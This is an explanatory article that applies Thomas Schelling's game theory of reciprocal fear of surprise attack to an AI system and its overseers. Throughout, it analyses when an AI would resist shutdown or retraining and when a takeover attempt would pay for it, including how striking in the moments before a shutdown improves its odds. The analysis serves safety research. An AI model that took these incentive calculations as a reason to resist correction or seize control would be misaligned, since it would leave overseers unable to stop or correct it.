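# Reciprocal fear of surprise attack between an AI system and its human overseers

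## What reciprocal fear of surprise attack is

Reciprocal fear of surprise attack is a situation in which two parties who would both prefer peace may attack each other anyway, because each suspects the other is about to attack. The economist Thomas Schelling named the problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) and explained it with a burglary. A householder hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and comes face to face with a burglar who also has a gun. The burglar would like to leave quietly, and the householder would like to let him, but one may still shoot for fear that the other is about to.

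Schelling (1960), who reprinted the paper in *The Strategy of Conflict*, builds up the danger in steps. The burglar may think that the householder wants to shoot, and so shoot first. The householder can foresee this, and now has to worry about a man who wishes nobody harm but may believe himself in danger. The burglar can foresee that worry, and expect a shot from a householder who is merely frightened. This reasoning has no natural end. Each further round of "he thinks I think he will shoot" seems to add another reason to fire, always in self-defence. Schelling remarks that "self-defence" becomes ambiguous when a person is defending himself only against the other man's self-defence.

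The guessing matters only because shooting first gives an advantage. If both men wore armour that would stop a first bullet, neither would gain by hurrying. Schelling assumed that the advantage of surprise is small enough that either side would still prefer no fight to a successful surprise attack. The temptation is then too small to cause an attack by itself, and the question is whether the guessing alone can make it large enough.

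The two sides need not be enemies. Schelling saw the same structure between business partners who could each run off with the joint funds, when each suspects the other a little and knows that the other suspects him. He also saw it in a gang under police pressure, whose members may kill a confederate to keep him quiet, while the confederate, expecting this, may talk to the police to save himself. A company and the AI system it runs are probably more like these uneasy partners than two hostile powers.

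### Where the idea came from

Schelling wrote the paper in London between February and April 1958, on leave from the economics department at Yale. *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, by the historian Benjamin Wilson (2019), reconstructs the circumstances. American planners had decided that the best way to protect their nuclear bombers was to get them into the air within minutes of a warning, and by October 1957 the commander of the bomber force was putting up to a third of it on fifteen-minute alert. This guarded against surprise attack, but it meant a false alarm could start a war, because bombers taking off in response would look to the other side like bombers on their way to attack. John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, saw the danger as soon as he heard the procedure explained in April 1958. That same month Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, described how two bomber fleets might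 sight each other over the Arctic and each conclude that war had begun. In Britain, where some of the American bombers were based, a series of incidents with crippled planes and stray bombs had already started a debate in Parliament and the press.

Most writers on deterrence at the time worried about an enemy who would weigh the costs and attack on purpose. Schelling thought hardly anyone would choose a nuclear war, and two governments were more likely to stumble into one. The RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force, published his paper in the spring of 1958, and it became chapter 9 of *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960.

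Schelling granted that people who vaguely sense that a situation is explosive may react violently. He asked whether two rational players who both understand their predicament can still be driven to attack by their expectations about each other. In a simple two-player game, their fears did not reinforce each other. He got the spiral he was looking for only when he let each side's readiness to shoot rise with its alarm, as it may when a warning system can mistake a seagull for a bomber. Wilson argues that the idea strategists took from the paper, that a standoff can be more or less stable, came from Schelling's early work on models of national income and owed little to game theory. Schelling estimated that his knowledge of game theory came from about a hundred hours with one book.

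### The AI and its overseers in the two roles

In the AI case, the AI system is in the burglar's place and its overseers are in the householder's. The overseers are the people and institutions that can stop, retrain or delete the system: the company that owns it and, behind the company, regulators, police and governments. A strike is an attempt to put the other side out of action. Overseers strike by shutting down, deleting or forcibly retraining the AI, and an AI strikes by seizing control. Preemption means striking because one believes the other side is about to strike.

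In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein define an attack in nearly the same way. They count as a human attack anything that keeps an AI from pursuing its goals, including total control, since an AI that works only for its owner's ends achieves none of its own. They also expect each side either to disable the other permanently or not to attack at all. An AI that killed one chief executive to prevent a shutdown would face reprisals from a far wider group of people, and overseers who disabled an AI only temporarily should expect it to retaliate.

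An AI's strike, seizing control, would look extraordinary from outside, while its overseers' strike, shutting the model down, would look like ordinary business. Software companies routinely retire old versions, and the law lets an owner delete a program at will. An AI trying to work out whether its overseers were about to preempt might therefore have trouble telling a preemptive shutdown from a routine one.

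An AI could have reason to avoid being switched off or retrained because either could keep it from achieving its goal. This usual argument goes back to a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) illustrates it with a chess program whose only purpose is to win. The program has a reason to stay on until the game is over, although nobody gave it any wish to survive, because it can't win if it is switched off. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes a shorter version from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". The argument also applies to retraining, because an AI that is given a new goal will do little for its old one. The general claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means is called instrumental convergence, and staying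 in operation is the standard example.

There is also a mathematical version, based on theorems that Turner and colleagues published in 2021. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains it with a small example. An agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. Either room leaves it some further choices, while shutting down leaves it none. Under most ways of assigning rewards to the places where the agent could end up, something in one of the rooms scores higher than being shut down, so the best plan is to stay on. Here "most" refers to all the reward functions that one could write down, but developers do not pick theirs at random.

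Even a small risk of shutdown can greatly reduce the future reward an AI expects. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI that earns the same reward at every step and values each step at 99 per cent of the one before. Its future is worth 100 steps of reward if there is no risk of shutdown, but only about 50 if there is a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at each step.

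None of this shows that a given AI will resist shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an AI has a reason to avoid shutdown when its goal requires it to keep running for some time, because an earlier shutdown would mean achieving less of that goal. A finished task gives it no such reason. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a more serious difficulty. Staying on may serve one of an agent's goals and damage another, such as respect for what people want, and nobody can tell whether the agent has more reason to stay on or shut down without knowing all its goals and how much each one weighs. That objection seems right. The AI still has a reason to avoid shutdown, but an assessor has to determine how strong it is case by case.

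It is hard to design an AI without this reason, though. Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some conditions that seem harmless will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

Overseers have reasons to fear the AI too. Developers give an AI its goals only indirectly, by rewarding behaviour during training, and Salib and Goldstein stress that no one can reliably check which goals the finished system has. In one of their examples, designers trained an AI to race a boat by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets. An overseer who cannot rule out a similarly unintended goal in a much more capable system, and who has followed the argument about chess and coffee, will conclude that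 the system may have a reason to escape human control. Many experts share this worry. Salib and Goldstein cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated, on average, a chance of about 19 per cent that loss of control over future systems leads to human extinction or something similarly bad. The survey is better evidence of how worried researchers are than of how large the risk is.

Reciprocal fear also requires that each side be able to hurt the other. Salib and Goldstein therefore limit their analysis to AI systems of "moderate power". Overseers can reliably control a weaker system whatever its goals, and a much stronger one could reliably overpower humanity and would have little to fear from it. A moderately powerful system has some chance of escaping control but takes a real risk by trying. When they wrote, Salib and Goldstein thought existing systems were too weak to qualify, because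 an owner could immediately switch off a model like GPT-4. They also report that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from public release because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. An assessor has to judge separately whether each new system is moderately powerful.

Treating the AI and its overseers as one player each is a simplification. Salib and Goldstein defend it for the AI by pointing out that many copies of a system effectively act as a single decision-maker if they share a goal and can coordinate. It fits the overseers less well, since they may disagree about whether to shut the system down.

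### Reading a payoff table

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can represent such a situation in a payoff table. The table lists what each side can do and how good each combination of choices is for each side. The one below uses Schelling's numbers, with an AI and its overseers in place of his two unnamed players. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

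| | Overseers hold back | Overseers strike |
|---|---|---|
| **AI holds back** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **AI strikes** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the overseers hold back, the AI gets 1 by holding back too and 0.5 by striking, so its best response is to hold back. If the overseers strike, the AI gets −0.5 by holding back and 0 by striking, so its best response is to strike. The overseers' payoffs mirror the AI's, so the same is true for them. The first-strike advantage is the difference between a side's payoff from striking first (0.5) and its payoff from being struck first (−0.5), which is 1 point.

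An equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. This table has two equilibria, one in which both sides hold back and one in which both strike. An assurance game is one in which each side likes mutual restraint best but prefers to attack if it expects an attack. Saklakov describes the confrontation between an AI and human authorities in these terms, with one peaceful and one violent equilibrium, and adds that people who only suspect an AI may shut it down first, even if it had no motive to fight.

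A dominant strategy is a choice that is best whatever the other side does. Neither side has one in the table above. If the payoff for an unprovoked strike rises from 0.5 to 1.5, striking becomes the dominant strategy for both. Both sides then strike and get 0 each, although they could have had 1 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Fear plays no part in it, because each side would attack even if it were certain that the other would hold back. Salib and Goldstein think present law puts humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, though they grant that one could also model the situation as an assurance game.

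In an assurance game, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Schelling assumed that two players will choose mutual restraint if both can see that it is best for both, so something has to start the fear. He used a small baseline chance that a side attacks for reasons other than fear, such as error, malfunction or real hostility.

Real payoffs need not be symmetrical, as they are in Schelling's version. In Saklakov's version, overseers who shut down an AI that would have cooperated lose its services but remain moderately well off, while overseers who trust an AI that then fights face a catastrophe. If that is roughly right, a needless shutdown is the less harmful mistake for the overseers. The AI, however, would lose everything it could have achieved.

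### What an assessor has to find out

The first question in judging whether a standoff could turn violent through fear is whether either side would attack even if it felt perfectly safe. If so, reassurance will not help. If not, the next questions are how likely an attack by the other side must seem before striking first becomes the better choice, and what could raise the estimates that high. False alarms can raise them when each side's alarm increases the other's, and so can doubt about the other side's goals.

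The assessor needs separate evidence on how strongly AI systems react to the threat of shutdown and how strongly people react to the fear of a takeover. The assessor then has to consider remedies, asking whether anyone can make a first strike less worthwhile and whether promises, trade or legal rights could make restraint believable. The last question is whether the fear, and the precautions people take because of it, could cause an attack that neither side would otherwise have made.

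## Would either side attack even if it felt safe?

Fear can cause a conflict only between parties who would otherwise leave each other alone. We can test whether this describes an AI and its overseers by asking whether either would attack if it were certain that the other never would. If a side would still attack, its motive is gain. Otherwise it has what Schelling (1980) calls no "fundamental" basis for attack.

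*Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses "greed" for what a player gains by attacking someone who holds back, compared with mutual restraint, and "fear" for what a player loses by holding back alone, compared with mutual attack. Both terms describe differences between payoffs, not feelings. A side passes the test if its greed is below zero. In Schelling's table, greed is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and fear is 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5. Both sides therefore pass, and only the expectation of an attack could make either of them strike.

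### When there is a contest at all

The test is worth running only if the two sides are rivals and can hurt each other. Salib and Goldstein's three conditions are conflicting goals, strategic reasoning and moderate power. Goldstein uses nearly the same list in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

An AI and its owner can have conflicting goals without any hostility. Computing power that the AI spends on its own goal is not available for the owner's, so the owner would rather run a system that shares the owner's goals. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. They also say that AI systems could end up in conflict even if each did exactly what its owners wanted, because the owners might be in conflict with one another. That conflict would be between groups of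 people rather than between an AI and its own overseers.

Strategic reasoning is the ability to predict what others will do and to plan accordingly. An AI without it would not foresee a shutdown, so it could not fear or prepare for one. Salib and Goldstein divide this ability into planning, working out what others believe and want, knowing one's own situation, and deceiving, and they find examples of each in systems that are now several years old. CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, beat the average human player partly by making alliances and then breaking them. Requiring strategic reasoning therefore probably rules out few current systems.

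An AI with moderate power, enough to threaten people but not to be sure of beating them, is harder to judge. Salib and Goldstein place this range at roughly human-level abilities, with a wide margin in both directions. The lower limit depends more on how well people can control the system than on its intelligence, so even a very clever system may fall below it. Goldstein compares a system above the upper limit to people who step on ant-hills, since the stronger side loses less in a conflict as the difference in power grows, and eventually loses nothing. Superhuman intelligence alone does not put an AI above that limit. The AI might still benefit from human work if its own time were better spent on something else, and it would lose that benefit by destroying the people who did the work.

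Power in this sense also depends on what a system can access, so an assessor has to consider that access as well as the model itself. The same model may be weak in a sealed test environment and moderately powerful once it has passwords to servers that its overseers do not control.

### A table in which both sides attack for gain

For AI systems that meet these conditions, Salib and Goldstein propose the following payoffs under present law. The AI's payoff again comes first.

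| | Overseers hold back | Overseers strike |
|---|---|---|
| **AI holds back** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **AI strikes** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

The payoffs rest on four assumptions. A successful attacker takes over resources that the other side would have used. Attacking reduces the attacker's payoff, because it requires weapons, causes damage and risks a counterattack. It is better to attack than to be attacked. If both sides attack, the fight destroys more than a one-sided attack would. The two sides' payoffs total 6,000 in peace, 5,000 after a one-sided attack and 2,000 after a fight.

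If the overseers hold back, the AI gets 5,000 by striking and 3,000 by holding back. If they strike, it gets 1,000 by striking and nothing by holding back. Striking is better either way, so it is the AI's dominant strategy, and the overseers' too. In the only equilibrium, both sides strike and each gets 1,000, instead of the 3,000 each would get if both held back.

Reassurance does not help here. Let *q* be the chance, in the AI's estimate, that its overseers will strike. By striking, the AI gains 2,000 if they hold back and 1,000 if they do not, so its expected gain is

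2,000 × (1 − *q*) + 1,000 × *q* = 2,000 − 1,000*q*.

This is above zero for every value of *q* and largest when *q* is zero. With these payoffs, if the overseers convinced the AI that they would never strike, striking would become more attractive to it, because they would be an undefended target.

Now lower the payoff for striking alone from 5,000 to 2,500 and leave everything else as it was.

| | Overseers hold back | Overseers strike |
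|---|---|---|
| **AI holds back** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 2,500 |
| **AI strikes** | 2,500, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

An AI that is sure its overseers will hold back now loses 500 by striking. Peace is now an equilibrium, since neither side gains by striking if the other holds back. War is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects a strike gets 1,000 by striking and nothing by holding back. Reassurance now matters because the AI does better to hold back as long as it thinks the chance of a strike by its overseers is below a threshold, called its tipping probability.

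Salib and Goldstein say that the exact numbers do not matter, only their relation to one another. That is true as long as a lone attack yields more than the 3,000 each side gets in peace. Elsewhere in the article they lower the payoff for a lone attack to 3,999 and still have a prisoner's dilemma. In their account the winner gets whatever survives the conflict, and the two sides have 6,000 between them in peace, so a lone attack is better than peace for the attacker only if more than half of that survives. They assume that five-sixths does. An AI that needed power stations, chip factories and the technicians who run them might well destroy more than half of what it wanted by attacking the people who provide it.

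### Why Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma

Salib and Goldstein name the assurance game and the game of chicken as alternatives to the prisoner's dilemma. The three games differ only in how each side ranks four outcomes. *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* gives the rankings for the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, which it calls the stag hunt. *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas* gives the ranking for chicken.

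| Game | Outcomes for one side, best to worst | Strikes if sure the other will hold back? | Strikes if sure the other will strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | striking alone, peace, fight, being struck | Yes | Yes |
| Assurance game | peace, striking alone, fight, being struck | No | Yes |
| Chicken | striking alone, peace, being struck, fight | Yes | No |

In the game of chicken, a fight is the worst outcome, so a side that expects an attack does better by giving way. An AI might be in this position if its overseers would store it after a quiet shutdown but delete every copy after a fight. An AI that expected a strike would then hold back, and the danger would come from one that felt sure its overseers would back down.

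Salib and Goldstein give two reasons for preferring the prisoner's dilemma. It is widely used to model conflicts, including those between people, in which no law protects the parties. It is also the hardest of these games to resolve, so a remedy that works there has passed a severe test. The second reason is a good one for lawyers designing a remedy, as they are in proposing that AI systems have rights to make contracts and own property. But it is not evidence that a particular AI and its overseers have these payoffs. An assessor who assumed a prisoner's dilemma for that reason would dismiss reassurance in the cases where it could work.

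They do have a more direct argument about the overseers. A company wants all the value its AI can produce, and any effort the AI puts into its own goals reduces that value. If a more obedient replacement is available, the company gains by switching, and it has the legal right to do so. Where this motive applies, the overseers would shut the AI down even if they felt safe, whatever the AI did.

### Filling in the table for a real system

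To find out whether a side would strike if it felt safe, an assessor only has to rank striking alone against peace, so the numbers need not be precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the payoffs in the basic game serve only to rank the outcomes.

An assessor first has to define peace. In Salib and Goldstein's table, the AI is free to pursue its own goals if its overseers hold back. Hardly any company offers that. When overseers hold back today, the system normally keeps working under supervision, which may be worth much less to the AI than the 3,000 in the table. The assessor also has to specify a period, since a company that doesn't want to shut a system down this month may fully intend to do so next year.

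Overseers who shut down a harmless AI would lose its work and the income from it, and they would have to move its users to something else. But they would also free computing power for a successor. Product plans are probably the best evidence of whether the gain outweighs the losses. Salib and Goldstein cite OpenAI's January 2026 announcement retiring GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. A company with a better model ready to launch may gain by retiring the old one, and the old model could correctly expect this.

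For the AI, the question is what it would gain from a takeover compared with continued service. Saklakov offers a formula. Let *r* be the reward the AI earns at each step, γ the weight it gives each step relative to the one before, *p* the chance of shutdown at each step, and *C* the cost of the takeover. The gain from taking over at once is then

γ*r* / (1 − γ) − *C* − *r* / (1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

The first term is the reward the AI receives after a takeover, when nobody can shut it down. The last is the reward it expects from staying in service. For the AI in Saklakov's earlier example, with γ at 0.99, *p* at 0.01 and *r* at 1, a takeover is worthwhile if it loses the AI less than 48.75 steps of reward. A less patient AI, with γ at 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance of shutdown at each step, would accept a loss of only about 3.7 steps.

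Setting *p*, the risk of shutdown, to zero shows whether the AI would attack without fear. Continued service is then worth 100 to the patient AI, and a takeover is still worth only 99 because the AI gives up one step of reward to carry it out. The AI would lose by attacking even if the attack had no other downside, so in this model its only reason to attack is the risk of being shut down. Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible if the AI would gain, or at least lose nothing, by a takeover. But he calculates the gain with a fixed risk of shutdown, and overseers who trusted the AI would presumably lower that risk. He mentions that the gain could rise if the AI expected an attack. By the same reasoning, it could fall if the AI felt safe, so some of the cases in which he rules out stable peace may be assurance games.

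Saklakov's formula leaves out two possibilities. A free AI might achieve more at each step than one in service, which would give it a reason to attack even if it felt safe. The takeover might also fail, but Saklakov assumes it always succeeds. Schelling accounts for failure by multiplying the value of winning by the chance of achieving surprise, and the same correction works for an AI.

Suppose there is no risk of shutdown, the fighting itself causes no losses, and a failed takeover leaves the AI with nothing. If service achieves 40 per cent as much for the AI at each step as freedom would, the patient AI gains from an attempt only if its chance of success is above about 40 per cent. If service achieves 80 per cent as much, the AI needs a chance of about 81 per cent. As a rough rule, a patient AI gains from an unprovoked takeover attempt only if its chance of success is greater than the share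 of its goals that it can already achieve in service. Any losses from fighting would raise the chance it needs.

A moderately powerful AI might or might not attack if it felt safe. Salib and Goldstein are pessimistic because the company owns all of the AI's time and everything it earns. An AI whose goal had nothing to do with its work would gain almost nothing by working for the company, so even a slim chance of escape would be worth taking. An AI that had mostly the goals its developers intended would get most of what it wanted by doing its job, so it would need to be nearly certain of success before attacking. If it also cared strongly about not harming people, it would have no reason to attack.

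The assessor still needs to know what each side would lose in a fight, because this determines how a side responds once it does expect a strike. An AI might lose copies of itself that would have survived an ordinary shutdown. Overseers might lose computer networks and power supplies, though they could still come out better than if the AI had taken them by surprise. An invented example puts these pieces together:

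| | Overseers hold back | Overseers strike |
|---|---|---|
| **AI holds back** | 60, 100 | 0, 80 |
| **AI strikes** | 50, −1,000 | 10, −300 |

Neither side would attack if it felt safe, because the AI would get 60 from service and 50 from an attempted takeover, while the overseers would get 100 from keeping the AI and 80 from shutting it down. Each would still attack if it expected an attack, so this is an assurance game. Now suppose a better replacement becomes available, and shutting down the harmless AI is worth 120 to the overseers instead of 80. They will now attack whatever the AI does. The AI still doesn't want to attack anyone who leaves it alone, but it can foresee the overseers' attack, and it gets 10 by fighting and nothing by waiting. Peace is no longer an equilibrium because the overseers would attack even if they felt safe, and it would be false to tell the AI that it has nothing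 to fear.

A slight preference for peace over a successful surprise attack is weak evidence of safety. Schelling concedes that when the preference is this slight, the two sides may not be confident that they understand each other. Saklakov proposes a margin of 5 per cent before calling an AI's incentive to attack significant, but admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. He also warns that calculating a very complex system's incentives exactly may be computationally infeasible.

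### Where such tables go wrong

A table that treats "the AI" and "humans" as one player each can hide the party that would actually attack. The company that decides on a shutdown gets most of the benefit, but Salib and Goldstein point out that anyone likely to take its side shares the risk of retaliation. A shutdown can therefore be worth the risk for the company but not for the public. Saklakov adds that one group of people might seize an AI for fear that another group would use it against them, and that one of several AI systems might attack people to get ahead of a rival system. Goldstein thinks separate AI systems could learn to act together, for example by pooling money or voting online, but could also do serious damage without much coordination, as guerrillas do. The assessor should run the test for every party that could attack alone, since one party failing it may be enough to start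 a fight.

Equal payoffs for the two sides are also assumed for convenience. Salib and Goldstein note that people start with far more resources than an AI, which might make it even worse for the AI to hold back while people attack. Equal payoffs would also miss cases like the invented example above, in which one side would attack for gain and the other only out of fear.

Many real shutdowns are pauses for repair, or retirements after which the company keeps the model on file, so it is also a mistake to count every shutdown as total defeat. Salib and Goldstein do so because they assume that every attack is meant to be permanent, although they grant that someone could dispute this. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that such assurance models allow only attack or surrender, give each player a single turn, and understate people's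 ability to show that they are willing to cooperate. Suppose that a temporary shutdown or retirement gave the AI a payoff of 1,500 in Salib and Goldstein's table instead of zero. An AI that expected one would do better to accept it than to fight for 1,000. If striking alone were also worth only 2,500 to the AI, holding back would be its best choice whatever its overseers did.

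## How much fear it takes before striking first pays

In an assurance game, a side does better to wait as long as the chance of being attacked is below its tipping probability. The tipping probability depends on what the side would lose by attacking an opponent who meant no harm and what it would lose by waiting if the opponent strikes.

### Schelling's limit

Schelling worked out the tipping probability for two players with identical payoffs. Peace is worth 1 to each player, and a fight in which both strike is worth 0. A player that strikes alone gets *h*, which is less than 1, and the player it surprises gets −*h*. Each player also has a baseline chance *P* of attacking even if it decides not to.

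Take an AI whose overseers have decided to hold back but have a baseline chance *P* of striking anyway. The AI can expect these payoffs:

Holding back: 1 × (1 − *P*) − *h* × *P*

Striking: *h* × (1 − *P*) + 0 × *P*

Holding back is better by 1 − *h* − *P*, so the AI should wait as long as *P* is below 1 − *h*. If *h* is 0.5, the limit is 50 per cent. If *h* is 0.9, so that a successful surprise is nearly as good as peace, the limit falls to 10 per cent. The AI's own baseline chance of attacking by accident reduces its control over what happens but does not change the limit.

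Schelling tried three pairs of baseline chances with *h* at 0.5. The table gives his results, with the AI and its overseers replacing his two players. The AI's figure comes first in each pair.

| Baseline chances of attack | Payoffs if both decide to hold back | Payoff to each from striking when the other has decided to hold back | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20% | 0.64, 0.64 | 0.40, 0.40 | Both hold back |
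| 20%, 80% | −0.14, 0.46 | 0.10, 0.40 | Both strike |
| 80%, 80% | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.10, 0.10 | Both strike |

In the first row, the risk of an accidental attack makes peace less valuable, but peace is still the best choice for both.

In the second row, only the overseers are unreliable. The AI strikes because 0.10 is better than −0.14. The overseers would rather hold back if the AI did, since 0.46 is better than 0.40, but they can see that it won't. So they strike too, and both sides end up with 0.

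In the third row, each side does better by striking, whatever the other decides, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. In Salib and Goldstein's version, both sides attack for gain, but here the underlying payoffs still favour peace, and striking is dominant only because the risk of an accidental attack is high. Peace would become possible again if both sides became more reliable. An assessor who finds that attacking is dominant for both sides should therefore check whether the cause is greed or unreliability.

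The change from peace to war is abrupt. If the AI's baseline chance stays at 20 per cent while the overseers' rises from 20 to 50 per cent, the AI's expected payoff falls gradually from 0.64 to 0.25, and the overseers' from 0.64 to 0.55. Just above 50 per cent, both payoffs drop to 0. The overseers lose more in this drop, although their own unreliability caused it.

At this point the AI would strike partly to defend itself and partly to gain from catching the overseers off guard. Schelling calls the hope of gain an "impurity" in the motive of self-defence. If the AI could never achieve surprise, a lone strike would be worth 0 to it instead of 0.5, and it would hold back until the overseers' chance of attack reached 1 / (1 + *h*), or about 67 per cent. When that chance is between 50 and 67 per cent, the AI strikes only because it might achieve surprise. Both sides can be better off in that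 range if the AI cannot achieve surprise.

### When the two sides have different payoffs

An AI and its overseers are unlikely to have the same payoffs. Schelling gives a more general rule in a footnote. A side should wait as long as

*P* / (1 − *P*) < cost of attacking wrongly / cost of wrongly failing to attack.

If a side strikes an opponent who would have left it alone, its loss is the payoff for peace minus the payoff for striking alone. If it waits and the opponent strikes, its loss is the payoff when both strike minus the payoff for being struck while waiting. The tipping probability is the first loss divided by the sum of the two losses.

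Here is the rule applied to some assumed payoffs:

| | Peace | Striking alone | Both strike | Struck while waiting | Cost of attacking wrongly | Cost of wrongly failing to attack | Tipping probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers | 100 | 90 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 14% |
| AI | 100 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 67% |

These overseers lose little by shutting down a harmless system, perhaps because they can replace it, but they lose a great deal if an AI attacks them by surprise. The AI would lose more by attacking overseers who meant it no harm, and it can save little by fighting once a shutdown is under way. Only comparisons within each row matter, because a payoff of 100 for the AI need not be worth as much as 100 for the overseers.

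Suppose each side has a 20 per cent baseline chance of attacking. That is below the AI's tipping probability but above the overseers', so the overseers strike. The AI foresees this and fights, because it gets 10 by fighting and nothing by waiting. Its high tipping probability therefore doesn't prevent the conflict. When the baseline chances are similar, the side with the lower tipping probability decides the outcome.

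The two sides may also have very different baseline chances of striking. If a company is 70 per cent likely to shut the AI down whatever the AI does, and the AI is only 5 per cent likely to attack without provocation, the AI is the side that tips into striking first. An assessor therefore has to compare each side's tipping probability with the other side's baseline chance of striking.

Overseers who fear a catastrophe have a much lower tipping probability. In the previous section's invented example comparing peace and war, the overseers got 100 from peace, 80 from a needless shutdown, −300 from a fight and −1,000 from a surprise takeover. Attacking needlessly therefore leaves them 20 worse off than peace, and failing to attack when the AI does leaves them 700 worse off than a fight, so their tipping probability is 2.8 per cent. The AI's tipping probability in that example is 50 per cent.

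Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, used nearly the same threshold to analyse nuclear deterrence in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), and called it the "critical risk". His version needs only three payoffs, because a side that strikes first does equally well whether or not the other was about to attack. The critical risk is the payoff for peace minus the payoff for striking first, divided by the payoff for peace minus the payoff for being struck.

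With the assumed payoffs above, Ellsberg's formula gives 10 per cent for the overseers, which is close to 14, but 20 per cent for the AI instead of 67. If the AI strikes when its overseers are already moving against it, Schelling's version assumes a fight that leaves it with 10, while Ellsberg's assumes that it still gets in first and receives the full 80. An AI that could act in the seconds between a decision to shut it down and the shutdown itself would be closer to Ellsberg's case, and much less fear would be enough to make striking first worthwhile. An assessor therefore needs to know how quickly each side can act as well as how much damage it can do.

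A tipping probability can also change while the chance of attack stays the same. Ellsberg lists a fall in the value of peace among the changes that could undo deterrence. If new restrictions reduced the value of service to the AI from 100 to 85, the AI would lose 5 instead of 20 by attacking when no attack was coming, and its tipping probability would fall from 67 to 33 per cent.

Ellsberg also recommended looking at how much better waiting is than striking. A small difference is fragile, because the estimates behind it may be wrong, the payoffs may shift, or somebody may act without calculating. If overseers with the payoffs in the table think there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI will attack, waiting is worth 90 to them and striking 87, so waiting is better by only 3. For an AI that thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its overseers will attack, waiting is better by 17.

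### Small risks over a long period

A baseline chance means little without a stated period. Schelling accounted for time by having the players move in turn, with some chance on each turn that a player attacks without deciding to.

The game can be solved by working backward from the last turn, when the player has nothing left to fear and chooses to hold back. One turn earlier, the other player faces only one possible accidental attack. A player with *n* of the opponent's turns still ahead faces a total risk of 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If this risk is above the player's tipping probability, striking is better than waiting. So in a long enough game, the player who moves first attacks immediately.

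Suppose an AI has a 1 per cent baseline chance of attacking each month. The chance that it attacks within a year is 11.4 per cent, which is below its overseers' tipping probability of 14.3 per cent. The total passes that limit in the sixteenth month, when it rises from 14.0 to 14.9 per cent. But overseers who expect the standoff to last at least sixteen months would not wait until then, because they have the most reason to strike at the beginning, when all of the risk is still to come. In a standoff with a known end, the danger falls as the end approaches. An AI with a tipping probability of 67 per cent that faced the same monthly risk from its overseers would hold back unless it expected the standoff to last at least 110 months, or more than nine years.

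This calculation assigns peace the same value however long it lasts. In practice a longer peace is usually worth more, because the overseers get useful work out of the AI every month, and this gives them a reason to accept a larger total risk. The calculation also treats each month's chance as independent of the others, which is reasonable for equipment failures but less so if the 1 per cent reflects doubt about whether the AI is hostile. In that case, every quiet month is some evidence that it is not.

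### Why fear of the other side's fear adds nothing

Schelling first tried to represent the spiral of suspicion as an endless series of probabilities. It began with the chance that the other player really wants to attack. Then came the chance that the other player thinks you want to attack, the chance that he thinks you think he wants to, and so on. The overall chance of attack would be

1 − (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂)(1 − *P*₃)…

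Schelling gave this approach up because no rule connects one term to the next. Each term is a separate guess, and a player can add only as many as he has the time and stamina to make. Schelling therefore started again with one baseline chance of attack for each player, known to both, and asked what their expectations about each other would add to it.

Reciprocal fear adds nothing to the risk of attack when each side's baseline risk is too low to make the other strike first. In the earlier example, the overseers would strike first if they thought an attack was more than 14 per cent likely, and the AI would do so above 67 per cent. Suppose the AI has a 10 per cent baseline chance of attacking and the overseers have a 20 per cent chance. The AI's 10 per cent is below the overseers' threshold, so they have no reason to strike. They also know that the 20 per cent risk the AI faces is below its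 threshold, so they need not worry that it will strike out of fear. The AI can follow the same reasoning, so it need not worry that the overseers fear such a strike.

If the AI's baseline chance rises to 15 per cent, the overseers strike, and the AI, knowing this, strikes too. War is then certain, but the 15 per cent was enough to cause it without any fear of the other side's fear. Once one side is over its limit, the other side's baseline chance makes no difference.

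So the known baseline chances either make an attack certain or leave the risk unchanged, and never increase it moderately. According to Wilson, this disappointed Schelling, who had hoped the two probabilities would raise each other. He got the same result from the game in which players take turns. Each turn could represent another round of "he thinks I think", but dividing a given total risk among more turns did not change what the players did.

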